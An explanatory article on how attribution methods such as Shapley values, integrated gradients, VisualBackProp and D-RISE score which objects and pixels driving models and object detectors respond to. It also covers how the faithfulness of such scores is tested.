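# Object importance in driving scenes: how attribution methods explain what autonomous vehicles respond to

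## What it means for an object to matter to a driving model

Attribution methods explain a neural network's output by giving each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much the output depended on it. Engineers use them on automated driving because the networks that detect pedestrians or plan a vehicle's path contain no readable rules, only a very large number of learned weights that turn a camera image into an output such as a brake command or a planned path. Early methods scored pixels and drew the scores over the image as a heatmap, or saliency map. Much recent work instead scores whole objects, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a traffic light, since people discuss and judge driving in terms of objects. The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the model drives, and its trajectory is the sequence of future positions, or waypoints, that the model plans for it.

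A self-driving car stops at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is halfway across. An observer can't tell whether it stopped for the light or for the pedestrian, because either would have been reason enough. If the driving model responds to red lights but has learned nothing useful about pedestrians, it behaves correctly here but may drive straight on when someone steps out while the light is green.

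An object in this scene can be important in three senses, and it can be important in one sense but not another. Human-judged importance is how much people say an object matters, or should matter, to the driver. Most people would name the pedestrian and the light and ignore the billboard. Safety importance depends on who would get hurt if the car ignored the object. A child hidden behind a parked van matters a great deal for safety, even though the child is out of the cameras' view and no annotator would label one. Model reliance is how much an object affects the output of a particular model, which is what attribution methods try to measure.

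A model can rely on things that no driver would mention. In *RISE*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a network that labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road under the car. An explanation that correctly includes the road scores worse when researchers grade it against a hand-drawn box around the car. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased objects one at a time from a driving model's camera images. In some scenes, erasing a pedestrian who had already crossed changed the planned trajectory more than erasing one who was stepping into the car's path. Their rankings varied considerably between random seeds, so no single case deserves much weight. But if the finding is right, the explanation is accurate and the model has a defect that an engineer would want to know about. A method that always highlighted the pedestrian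 in the car's path would look better but hide that defect.

### The models that need explaining

An object detector takes a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of points from laser ranging) and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence. It does not drive, so an engineer wants to know why it reported or missed a given object.

Some planners receive a list of objects found by a detector, with each object's position, size and speed, and turn the list into a trajectory. Removing an object from the input only requires deleting its row.

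An end-to-end planner is a jointly trained network that maps sensor input to a trajectory. UniAD, for example, still detects objects and forecasts their motion along the way, but those steps are trained to serve planning. A pedestrian in the input is a patch of pixels, perhaps in several cameras and over several frames, rather than a row in a table that can be deleted. Removing the pedestrian therefore means filling the patch with something else.

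A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a driving model built on a vision-language model. It outputs a trajectory and often text, which sometimes includes a reasoning trace about the scene. That trace may not match what influenced the trajectory. Alpamayo 1, the NVIDIA model that Panda and colleagues examined, is a VLA.

A model's inputs limit what an explanation of it can contain. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, applied one attribution method to two models. The first, a lane-change model, uses vehicle measurements, and the explanation of a move to the left consisted of the ego vehicle's minimum speed and the largest gap in front of the vehicle ahead in the left lane. The second uses camera images, and the explanation consisted of a traffic light and a white car ahead.

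An object's importance depends just as much on which output is being explained, so an attribution means little unless it states that output. For a detector, the natural output to explain is the confidence of one box. For a planner, it could be the speed two seconds from now, the brake command, or how far the whole trajectory moves. A parked van may shift the path half a metre sideways without changing the speed, so it matters to the trajectory but not to the speed.

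Researchers run these models on recordings or in simulation. nuScenes is a public dataset of driving scenes, each about 20 seconds long, recorded in Boston and Singapore with six synchronised cameras and lidar. Tests on it are open-loop, because the model's outputs don't affect the recorded traffic. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator in which the model's braking and steering change what happens next.

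### Four ways to compute a score

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$. The definition includes a baseline because people assign blame by comparison. Someone who says that a traffic light caused the car to stop is comparing the scene with one in which the light was absent, and somebody has to decide what that other scene looks like.

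Many methods make the comparison literally, by removing things. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 published methods differ in only three choices: how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they boil the measurements down to a score. Write $D$ for the set of all $d$ objects in the scene and $u(S)$ for the measured output when only the objects in $S$ are present. Leave-one-out removal takes away one object and records the change:

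$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

One way to test whether an object matters to a driving model is to remove it from the scene and run the model again. People reason this way informally when they ask whether a crash would have happened without the ice. The altered scene is called a counterfactual, and Covert and colleagues trace the logic back to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference". The test needs only one extra run of the model per object.

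The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Start with an empty scene, add the objects one by one in some order, and note how much the output changes when object $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big)$$

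The term in the last brackets is what $i$ adds to a scene that already contains $S$, and the factors before it weight each $S$ by how often $S$ is the set of objects that arrived before $i$. Shapley values are attractive as explanations because they add up to $u(D) - u(\{\})$, the whole difference between the full scene and the empty one. In addition, two objects that add the same amount to every possible scene get the same score, and an object that never changes anything gets zero. Computing the values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the objects, which takes $2^{20}$, or just over a million, runs for a street with 20 objects. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of the subsets.

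Other methods remove nothing and use calculus. The gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

measures how fast the output would change if $x_i$ changed by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network yields it for every pixel at once. Its weakness is that a tiny change may do nothing even where a large one would do a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output. A network that is completely sure of its answer is often on such a plateau.

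Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, so that the slope on the way to the plateau counts too:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The results add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, much as Shapley values do, and 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough in practice.

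The attribution then depends on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition, but a black image does not represent an empty road, and Shi and colleagues argue that conventions from image classification work poorly for driving. A classifier with thousands of labels can reach a baseline score near zero, whereas a lane-change model has only three outputs (keep lane, go left, go right), so it no longer favors a decision once that decision's probability falls below one third. Shi and colleagues therefore search for a baseline near the actual input with a score of about 0.3, and they replace the straight line from baseline to input with a path that follows the network's internal features.

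### The crossing in numbers

Suppose the model drives at 10 m/s but stops if the red light or the pedestrian is present. The billboard has no effect. Let $u(S)$ be the reduction in speed when the objects in the set $S$ are present, so $u(S) = 10$ if $S$ contains the light, the pedestrian or both, and $u(S) = 0$ otherwise.

Under leave-one-out removal, the light scores $10 - 10 = 0$ because the car still stops for the pedestrian when the light is removed. The pedestrian also scores 0 because the car still stops for the light. The billboard scores 0 too. Taken at face value, these scores imply that none of the three objects caused the car to stop, and that the billboard matters as much as the pedestrian.

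An object's Shapley value is its average effect over the six orders in which the three objects can be added to the scene. Whichever of the light and the pedestrian is added first lowers the speed by 10 m/s, and the other then adds nothing because the car is already stationary. Each is added before the other in three of the six orders, so each scores $(3 \times 10 + 3 \times 0)/6 = 5$. The billboard scores 0, and the three scores sum to the full 10 m/s.

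The difference comes from redundancy. Leave-one-out removal tests each cause only in the nearly complete scene, where it has a backup. Shapley values also draw on scenes without the backup, where the cause shows its effect. Covert and colleagues warn more generally that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to a whole group of correlated features that matter a lot together. The example is realistic. Panda and colleagues describe a scene in which a person on the crosswalk and two red signals all call for a stop, and they count this overlap as a basic limit on what erasing single objects can reveal.

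It would be a mistake to conclude that the Shapley value is simply the better score. Consider a second, much worse model that stops only when the light is red *and* a pedestrian is crossing. Now removing either one sets the car moving, so leave-one-out gives the light and the pedestrian 10 each. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 0, exactly as before, because this time the second arrival always gets the credit. To include the gradient methods, let the strength of the light and of the pedestrian, $l$ and $p$, vary between 0 and 1. The first model reduces the speed by $10 \min(1, l + p)$ and the second by $10 \max(0, l + p - 1)$. With both at full strength and a baseline of zero, the scores for light, pedestrian and billboard are:

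| Score | Model that stops for either | Model that stops only for both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Gradient | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Shapley value | 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |

The second model would run over a pedestrian at a green light, yet neither the Shapley value nor integrated gradients distinguishes it from the first. Leave-one-out does, but it doesn't show what the first model responds to. Removing the objects together as well as separately solves both problems. For two objects, this takes only four runs, and the results fully describe how those objects affect the model's behaviour.

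Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different results. Suppose a planner drives at the lower of two speeds, 1 m/s because of a queue ahead and 3 m/s because of a bend, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the queue, because its speed is the lower one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the output evenly, because the car does not move while either speed is still at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the example in abstract form, call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". That seems right, since the two methods measure different things, and a report of either score should state which method was used.

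### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a driving model stops at a crossing where a pedestrian is present, but does so because it has learned to stop at painted stripes. The correct heatmap would highlight the stripes, though most viewers would trust one that highlighted the pedestrian instead.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language models, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and the distinction also applies to driving models. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous because somebody will act on it. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An investigator with a heatmap from a crashed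 car would be in much the same position.

They draw from this a strict rule that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The rule also excludes labels in which people have marked what ought to matter. Such labels are useful for checking whether a model and a person attend to the same objects, but close agreement between an explanation and the labels is no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

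An explanation's usefulness is also no evidence that it accurately describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights explained how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of models that supposedly explain themselves, for instance through attention weights, the internal numbers some networks use to weigh parts of the input against each other.

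They think perfect faithfulness is too much to ask, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They would rather know how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. Six years later, that is still hard to establish. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. It explains that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task or model.

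### Deletion, insertion and the trouble with black patches

The most important proxy for object scores is that removing the parts of the input an explanation ranks highest should change the model's output. Petsiuk and colleagues turned this into two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of decreasing importance, plots the model's confidence against the fraction removed, and measures the area under the curve. A good explanation makes confidence drop sharply early on, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts both tests to detectors by measuring how similar the detector's output on the altered image is to the original detection.

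The tests work for objects as well as pixels. At the crossing, the first model stops for either the light or the pedestrian. Removing the light, then the pedestrian, then the billboard gives speed reductions of 10, 10, 0 and 0, and an area of 5. Ranking the billboard first gives 10, 10, 10 and 0, and an area of about 8.3, so the smaller area correctly identifies the better ranking. The test works despite the redundant causes because each object stays removed when the next one is taken out. Leave-one-out scores are all zero here, so they provide no ranking to test, and the result would depend on how the software broke the tie.

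All of this assumes that an object can be removed from the network's input. A camera image cannot have a hole in it, so the software has to fill the region with some colour, usually black or grey, which produces a picture unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a score might then drop merely because the network was not trained on such images. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that the fill can even add evidence. For example, a classifier may report a balloon when an oval region is revealed on a plain canvas.

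Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It classified a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle" or a "jigsaw puzzle", depending on the pattern of the patches. With a quarter of the image blacked out, its predictions were largely unrelated to the subject. The researchers also ran a version of the deletion test on ResNet-50 with four sets of importance scores: the network's own, those from a copy with a different random seed, those from a different type of network, and a random set. All four flipped the predictions at about the same rate. The black patches themselves were changing the predictions, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from random scores.

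The choice of fill colour also matters. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports that using a different fill image changed both the heatmaps from RISE and their test scores, and concludes that nobody should use the available methods in practice. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence requires, because some remedies work. Jain and colleagues repeated their tests on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of separate patches, and left out the patches they wanted to remove. The network's own explanation then clearly beat the random one. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with missing patches also helped. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) finds that a linear correction of the network's raw output scores was enough to reduce the bias in its experiments, but cautions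 that this may not work on some kinds of model.

Jain and colleagues worked with image classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ for a planner, but a planner is probably affected too. It could easily treat a black rectangle in the lane ahead as an obstacle. The car would then stay stopped even with the pedestrian erased, and the pedestrian would seem not to matter. To avoid this, Panda and colleagues use inpainting, in which an image generator fills the gap with realistic road and background.

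Realistic replacement is difficult because the rest of the scene carries information about whatever is missing. Covert and colleagues favour replacing a removed feature with the values it would probably have, given everything that remains, but they concede that a feature can then look important when the model never uses it. In the crossing example, suppose the model responds only to the light, which is red 40% of the time in general and 90% of the time when someone is crossing. With neither object known, the expected speed reduction is 4 m/s. With only the pedestrian known, it is 9 m/s, because a pedestrian makes a red light likely. With the light known, it is 10 m/s, whether or not the pedestrian is also known. The Shapley values are 3.5 m/s for the light and 2.5 m/s for the pedestrian, even though the model ignores the pedestrian.

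To find out what the model itself relies on, an engineer has to change the light while keeping the pedestrian in place, even if that combination is rare on real streets. The engineer also has to decide what replaces the red light, because the model may well behave differently at a crossing with a green light than at one with no light at all.

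## Heatmaps for a steering network: NVIDIA's PilotNet

In 2016 PilotNet became the first NVIDIA system to steer a car along a road. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to pick out local patterns. It takes a picture from a front-facing camera and outputs a single number, the steering command. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives its size as 250,000 parameters, which was small even for its time.

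NVIDIA's engineers trained PilotNet to imitate human driving by pairing each camera image with the driver's steering at that moment, expressed as $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius of the turn in metres. This value is zero on a straight road and 0.02 on a bend with a radius of 50 metres. They added images that simulated a car off centre or at an angle, paired with the steering that would bring it back to the middle of the lane. Nobody labelled lane markings, kerbs or other cars, so the engineers did not know which of these the network had learned to steer by.

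Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, describe a network of nine layers. The first applies a fixed normalisation, and the next five are convolutional layers, each of which produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers, called activations, that records how strongly one filter responded at each place in the image. Three fully connected layers then combine the results into the steering command. By 2020, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, PilotNet instead produced a trajectory and lane boundaries, and a separate controller did the steering.

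### VisualBackProp, step by step

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, built their heatmap method as a debugging tool for steering networks. They reasoned that the deepest feature maps contain mostly information that bears on the output, but at low resolution, while the shallow ones are sharp but full of irrelevant detail. The method combines them:

1. Average the feature maps within each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
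2. Enlarge the averaged map of the last convolutional layer to the size of the map one layer below. The enlargement spreads each value over the area that the filter covered, with all weights set to 1.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, point by point, by the averaged map of the lower layer.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the map is as large as the input image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

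Because the layers' averaged activations are multiplied, a spot stays bright only if the network is active there in every layer. If the averaged activations at a lane marking are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 in three successive layers, the product is 0.36. A crosswalk stripe might score 1.0 in the first layer, but the product is zero if the last layer does not respond to it.

The heatmaps looked sensible. In one image from the 2017 paper, the lane lines and the bottoms of cars are bright and a nearly horizontal crosswalk line is dark. On a street without markings, the parked cars are bright instead. Another heatmap highlights a half-hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed the training data contained nothing like it.

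The method was also fast, taking 2.0 milliseconds per image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that passes the output score back through the network, took 24.6 milliseconds and gave similar maps. NVIDIA's method was fast enough to run in the test car, where a monitor displayed the highlighted regions beneath the live camera picture.

The method is fast partly because it never uses the three fully connected layers, which turn the features into a steering command. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects to this omission. The objection is serious because the heatmap would be the same whether those layers steered the car towards a highlighted object, steered it away or ignored the object.

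The mathematics in the 2016 paper reveals another omission. Bojarski and colleagues first define the contribution of a pixel $X$ to the last convolutional layer, and then prove what their algorithm computes:

$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} \frac{a_e}{a_e + b_e}\, w_e, \qquad \phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

Here $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's value, $c$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all paths $P$ through the network from the pixel to the last convolutional layer. Each connection $e$ on a path has a weight $w_e$ and leads to a neuron with activation $a_e$ and bias $b_e$. The second formula drops the weights, so a feature that the next layer subtracts counts as much as one that it adds. The researchers argue that the two formulas differ little when the filters are small, but they leave to future work whether both would rank pixels in the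 same order.

### The pixel-shift test

The 2016 paper judged the heatmaps by eye and acknowledged that there was no standard way to measure their quality. The following year, Bojarski and colleagues tested the heatmaps by shifting parts of the input image. They took all pixels where the heatmap exceeded a threshold, widened these regions by 30 pixels, and treated everything else as background. They slid the highlighted regions sideways while keeping the background in place, gave PilotNet the altered image, and recorded the change in $1/r$. They repeated this with the background alone and with the whole image, and took the median change over 200 images.

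Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the highlighted regions, taken together, contain most of what PilotNet steers by. The test measures the network's output rather than people's opinions of whether the map looks right. It also partly answers the objection about the fully connected layers, because the steering would not have changed if those layers had ignored the highlighted features.

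The test provides much less evidence about individual objects. A highlighted region might contain a lane marking, a parked car and a bush, and the result would be the same even if only the lane marking affected the steering. Widening the highlighted regions also makes the test easier to pass, because a line 5 pixels wide becomes a strip 65 pixels wide, most of which the heatmap never highlighted. The paper does not report how much of the image the widened regions covered or compare them with random regions of the same size. It also does not try the output of a simple edge detector, which might well have passed, since a lane-keeping network would be expected to use the edges of lanes and roads.

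### Masking one region at a time

At about the same time, *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested highlighted regions individually. Its network has the same five-layer convolutional design as PilotNet, followed by an attention layer. The convolutional part divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 positions and describes each with 64 features. The attention layer gives each position a weight, with the 200 weights summing to 1, and multiplies that position's features by its weight before the network computes the steering. The heatmap shows these weights, so unlike a VisualBackProp heatmap, it displays numbers that the network uses.

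A region can have a high attention weight without affecting the steering. The attention layer has to let through anything that might matter, and later layers may then discard it. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in the part of the image where road signs usually stand.

To filter out such regions, they sampled 500 points from the heatmap, with more points where attention was high, and grouped nearby points into "blobs". They blacked out each blob in the camera image, ran the network again and dropped the blob from the heatmap if the steering prediction got no worse. The test found no effect for 62% of the blobs on recordings from the driving-software company Comma.ai and 58% on highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre, so the raw heatmap could not be read as a list of causes.

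The attention layer reduced accuracy little, if at all. On the Comma.ai recordings, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 for a PilotNet-style network without attention. These were open-loop tests, so they don't show how well either network would have kept a car in its lane.

The percentages are not fully reliable. Masking one blob at a time (leave-one-out removal) can miss regions that matter, because if the network can steer by either the left or the right lane marking, both may count as having no effect. Black patches can disturb the steering themselves, which makes an irrelevant region seem to matter. Kim and Canny also looked for a drop in accuracy relative to the human driver rather than any change in output. If a shadow was pulling the steering off course, masking it would have improved the prediction, so the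 filter would have removed the shadow from the heatmap even though an engineer would need to see it.

### Heatmaps that survive random weights

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. This network could memorise the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

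Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, failed. Its maps are crisp and attractive, but they stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

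With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, so evidence for the label could no longer be distinguished from evidence against it. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which lets the photograph itself show through.

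Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and its output strongly resembled some of the heatmaps. This is a particular problem for driving, because lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all edges, and a heatmap can highlight them all without containing any information about the model. VisualBackProp would fail the first stage of the weight test by design, because randomising the fully connected layers cannot change its map. Only an experiment could show how much the map changes once the convolutional layers are also randomised.

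*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation, arguing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object, since there is little else to highlight. The researchers therefore made images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

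Street scenes contain many objects, so the modified test is closer to driving. But it leaves some doubt about guided backpropagation. In the original experiments, the method produced nearly unchanged maps for ruined networks, and an engineer with a single heatmap cannot tell which situation applies. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both original tests to detectors.

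### From pixels to objects

Even with a faithful heatmap, the viewer has to work out which object a bright patch belongs to. In *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) show an image in which a traffic light overlaps a building, so the viewer cannot tell from the heatmap alone which of the two mattered. They use an image generator that builds a street scene out of ellipses, each representing an object or a part of the scene. They then trace the attribution back through the generated image to the ellipses, which they have labelled with names such as "traffic light" or "car". Because the driving model is responding to the generated image, the explanation applies to the real image only if the two are similar enough.

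A simpler approach is to cover an object's bounding box and record how much the prediction changes. In 2024 a group at Nagoya University asked whether the resulting object scores are less faithful than pixel scores, given that the network itself processes pixels. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the two kinds of explanation with a deletion test. The difficulty was that masking three cars hides far more of the image than masking three pixels, so they compared explanations only at equal masked area:

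$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{F1}\big(f(m_a(x)),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $m_a(x)$ is the image $x$ with the most important $a$ percent of its area masked, $f$ is the driving model, and F1 measures how well the model's predictions on the masked and original images agree. The models predicted whether the car could accelerate, steer left or steer right. The group averaged over the dataset and computed the area under $g$ for masks of 1% to 60%, because the objects never covered more than 60% of an image. As in other deletion tests, a smaller area under $g$ is better.

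| Driving model | Object masking | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

Object masking came first on all three models, though its lead over integrated gradients was small on two of them. The comparison also favours object masking, because the method scores each object by how much the prediction changes when it is masked, and the test measures the same change when the top-scoring objects are masked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this match and offer it as the reason for the high score, but it is better treated as a reason to discount the result. The results still show that scoring whole objects need not make an explanation less faithful, which was the original worry.

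The group also measured plausibility, which they call persuasibility. Only five participants rated the maps. Their average ratings, depending on the model, ranged from 3.52 to 4.20 out of 5 for the object maps and from 2.74 to 3.43 for the pixel maps. *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints*, by Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, gives an example of a convincing but misleading map. A model made a wrong prediction because of a distant vehicle on the right. Its heatmap highlighted many things, including a much closer vehicle on the left, where a person would expect a highlight. A viewer would probably have approved of the map and missed the cause of the error.

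Attributing decisions to objects instead of pixels still leaves the problem of how to divide the credit. The lane-change model that Shi and colleagues studied has 448 inputs: seven statistics, such as the minimum and the 75th percentile, for each of eight measurements of each of eight vehicles. They report that Aumann-Shapley attribution, a continuous version of the Shapley value that includes integrated gradients as its straight-line case, can credit irrelevant features in this model. Halfway along a straight line from a baseline of zeros to the real input, every speed and distance is half its real value, which may describe traffic that never occurs. The gradients there can be large for features irrelevant to the actual decision.

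Their 2024 paper says that the choice of path should ideally make no difference, and attributes any difference to the approximations used to compute the integral. But the path can change how credit is divided among the inputs, though not the total, even when the integral is computed exactly. For the earlier planner that drives at the lower of two speeds, the straight-line path gives all the credit to the queue. A path that raises the queue's speed from zero to its full value before raising the bend's gives all the credit to the bend.

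When they removed features in order of importance, starting with the least important, the lane-change model's decision score held up better with their own path than with a straight line (0.889 against 0.808, where higher is better). They also retrained the model without some of its inputs. Leaving out the standard deviations, which had received only 1.6% of the total attribution, did not reduce accuracy, but leaving out the 75th percentiles, which had received 24.3%, reduced it significantly. Because retraining produces a new model, these results show which statistics are useful for predicting lane changes, and only indirectly which ones the original model relied on.

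## Why a detector reported an object: D-RISE and OccAM's Laser

A steering network like PilotNet produces one number, so a heatmap has only one output to explain. An object detector may report 30 objects in one image, and an engineer usually wants an explanation for one of them, such as a pedestrian beside a bus shelter. The explanation has to be specific to that object's box and account for the box's position as well as its class.

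### From random masks to detections

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues built for image classifiers, needs no access to the inside of the network. It blacks out random parts of the image, runs the network, and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel's score is the average output over the runs in which that pixel stayed visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

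Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is a mask with value 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it turns black, and $f$ is the network's confidence in the class. $N$ is the number of masks, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the probability that a pixel stays visible.

Masking every pixel independently would create too many combinations to sample, and scattered changes to single pixels can by themselves distort a network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw each mask on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another. With ResNet-50, RISE outperformed Grad-CAM on deletion (0.108 against 0.123) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677), though some of its maps were noisy because even thousands of masks are a small sample of those possible.

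A detector has no single output to average. On each masked image it produces a new list of candidate boxes, and none of them need coincide with the original detection. D-RISE, the method introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, looks for the candidate that best matches the detection to be explained. Each candidate $d_j$ has a box $L_j$, a list of class probabilities $P_j$ and, in some detectors, an objectness score $O_j$, the probability that the box contains an object of any class. Its similarity to the target detection $d_t$ is

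$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t \rVert \, \lVert P_j \rVert} \cdot O_j$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities. D-RISE multiplies the three factors, so a candidate has to match on all of them to score well. Each mask's weight is the highest similarity among its candidates, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of all the masks.

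Suppose the target is a pedestrian, with class probabilities of 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "cyclist". When a mask hides the legs, the best candidate has an IoU of 0.8, class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 (a cosine of 0.97) and an objectness of 0.9, so the mask gets a weight of $0.8 \times 0.97 \times 0.9 = 0.70$. A candidate around another pedestrian nearby may have a higher confidence, but with an IoU of 0.1 it can't score above 0.1. When a different mask hides the head and shoulders, the best candidate has an IoU of 0.5, class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 (a cosine of 0.71) and an objectness of 0.4, so that mask gets a weight of 0.14.

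If the weight is 0.90 when both parts are visible and 0 when neither is, and all four cases are equally common, the head and shoulders score $(0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80$ and the legs score $(0.90 + 0.14)/2 = 0.52$. A patch of sky with no effect on the detector scores the average of all four weights, about 0.44, so the legs matter only slightly more than an irrelevant pixel. D-RISE skips the division by $\mathbb{E}[M]$, which would rescale the map without changing the ranking of the pixels.

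With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions first and then classifies them. The same runs can be used to explain every detection in the image. D-RISE can also produce a map for an object the detector missed, if a person draws a box around it. For a missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, which suggests that the network had picked up the relevant features but lost the object at a later stage. An empty map would have suggested that the network had never learned those features. If the missed object were a pedestrian, these two failures would need different fixes.

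### How well D-RISE passed its tests

The most convincing test used a defect that the researchers had planted, so they knew what a correct explanation should contain. They placed a coloured dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images, then trained YOLOv3 on them. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE highlighted the dot. In a similar test with stop signs, the detector found a real stop sign but also mistook a blue sign below it for one. D-RISE highlighted the dot for the false detection but not for the real sign. These are individual examples, and the paper gives no success rate.

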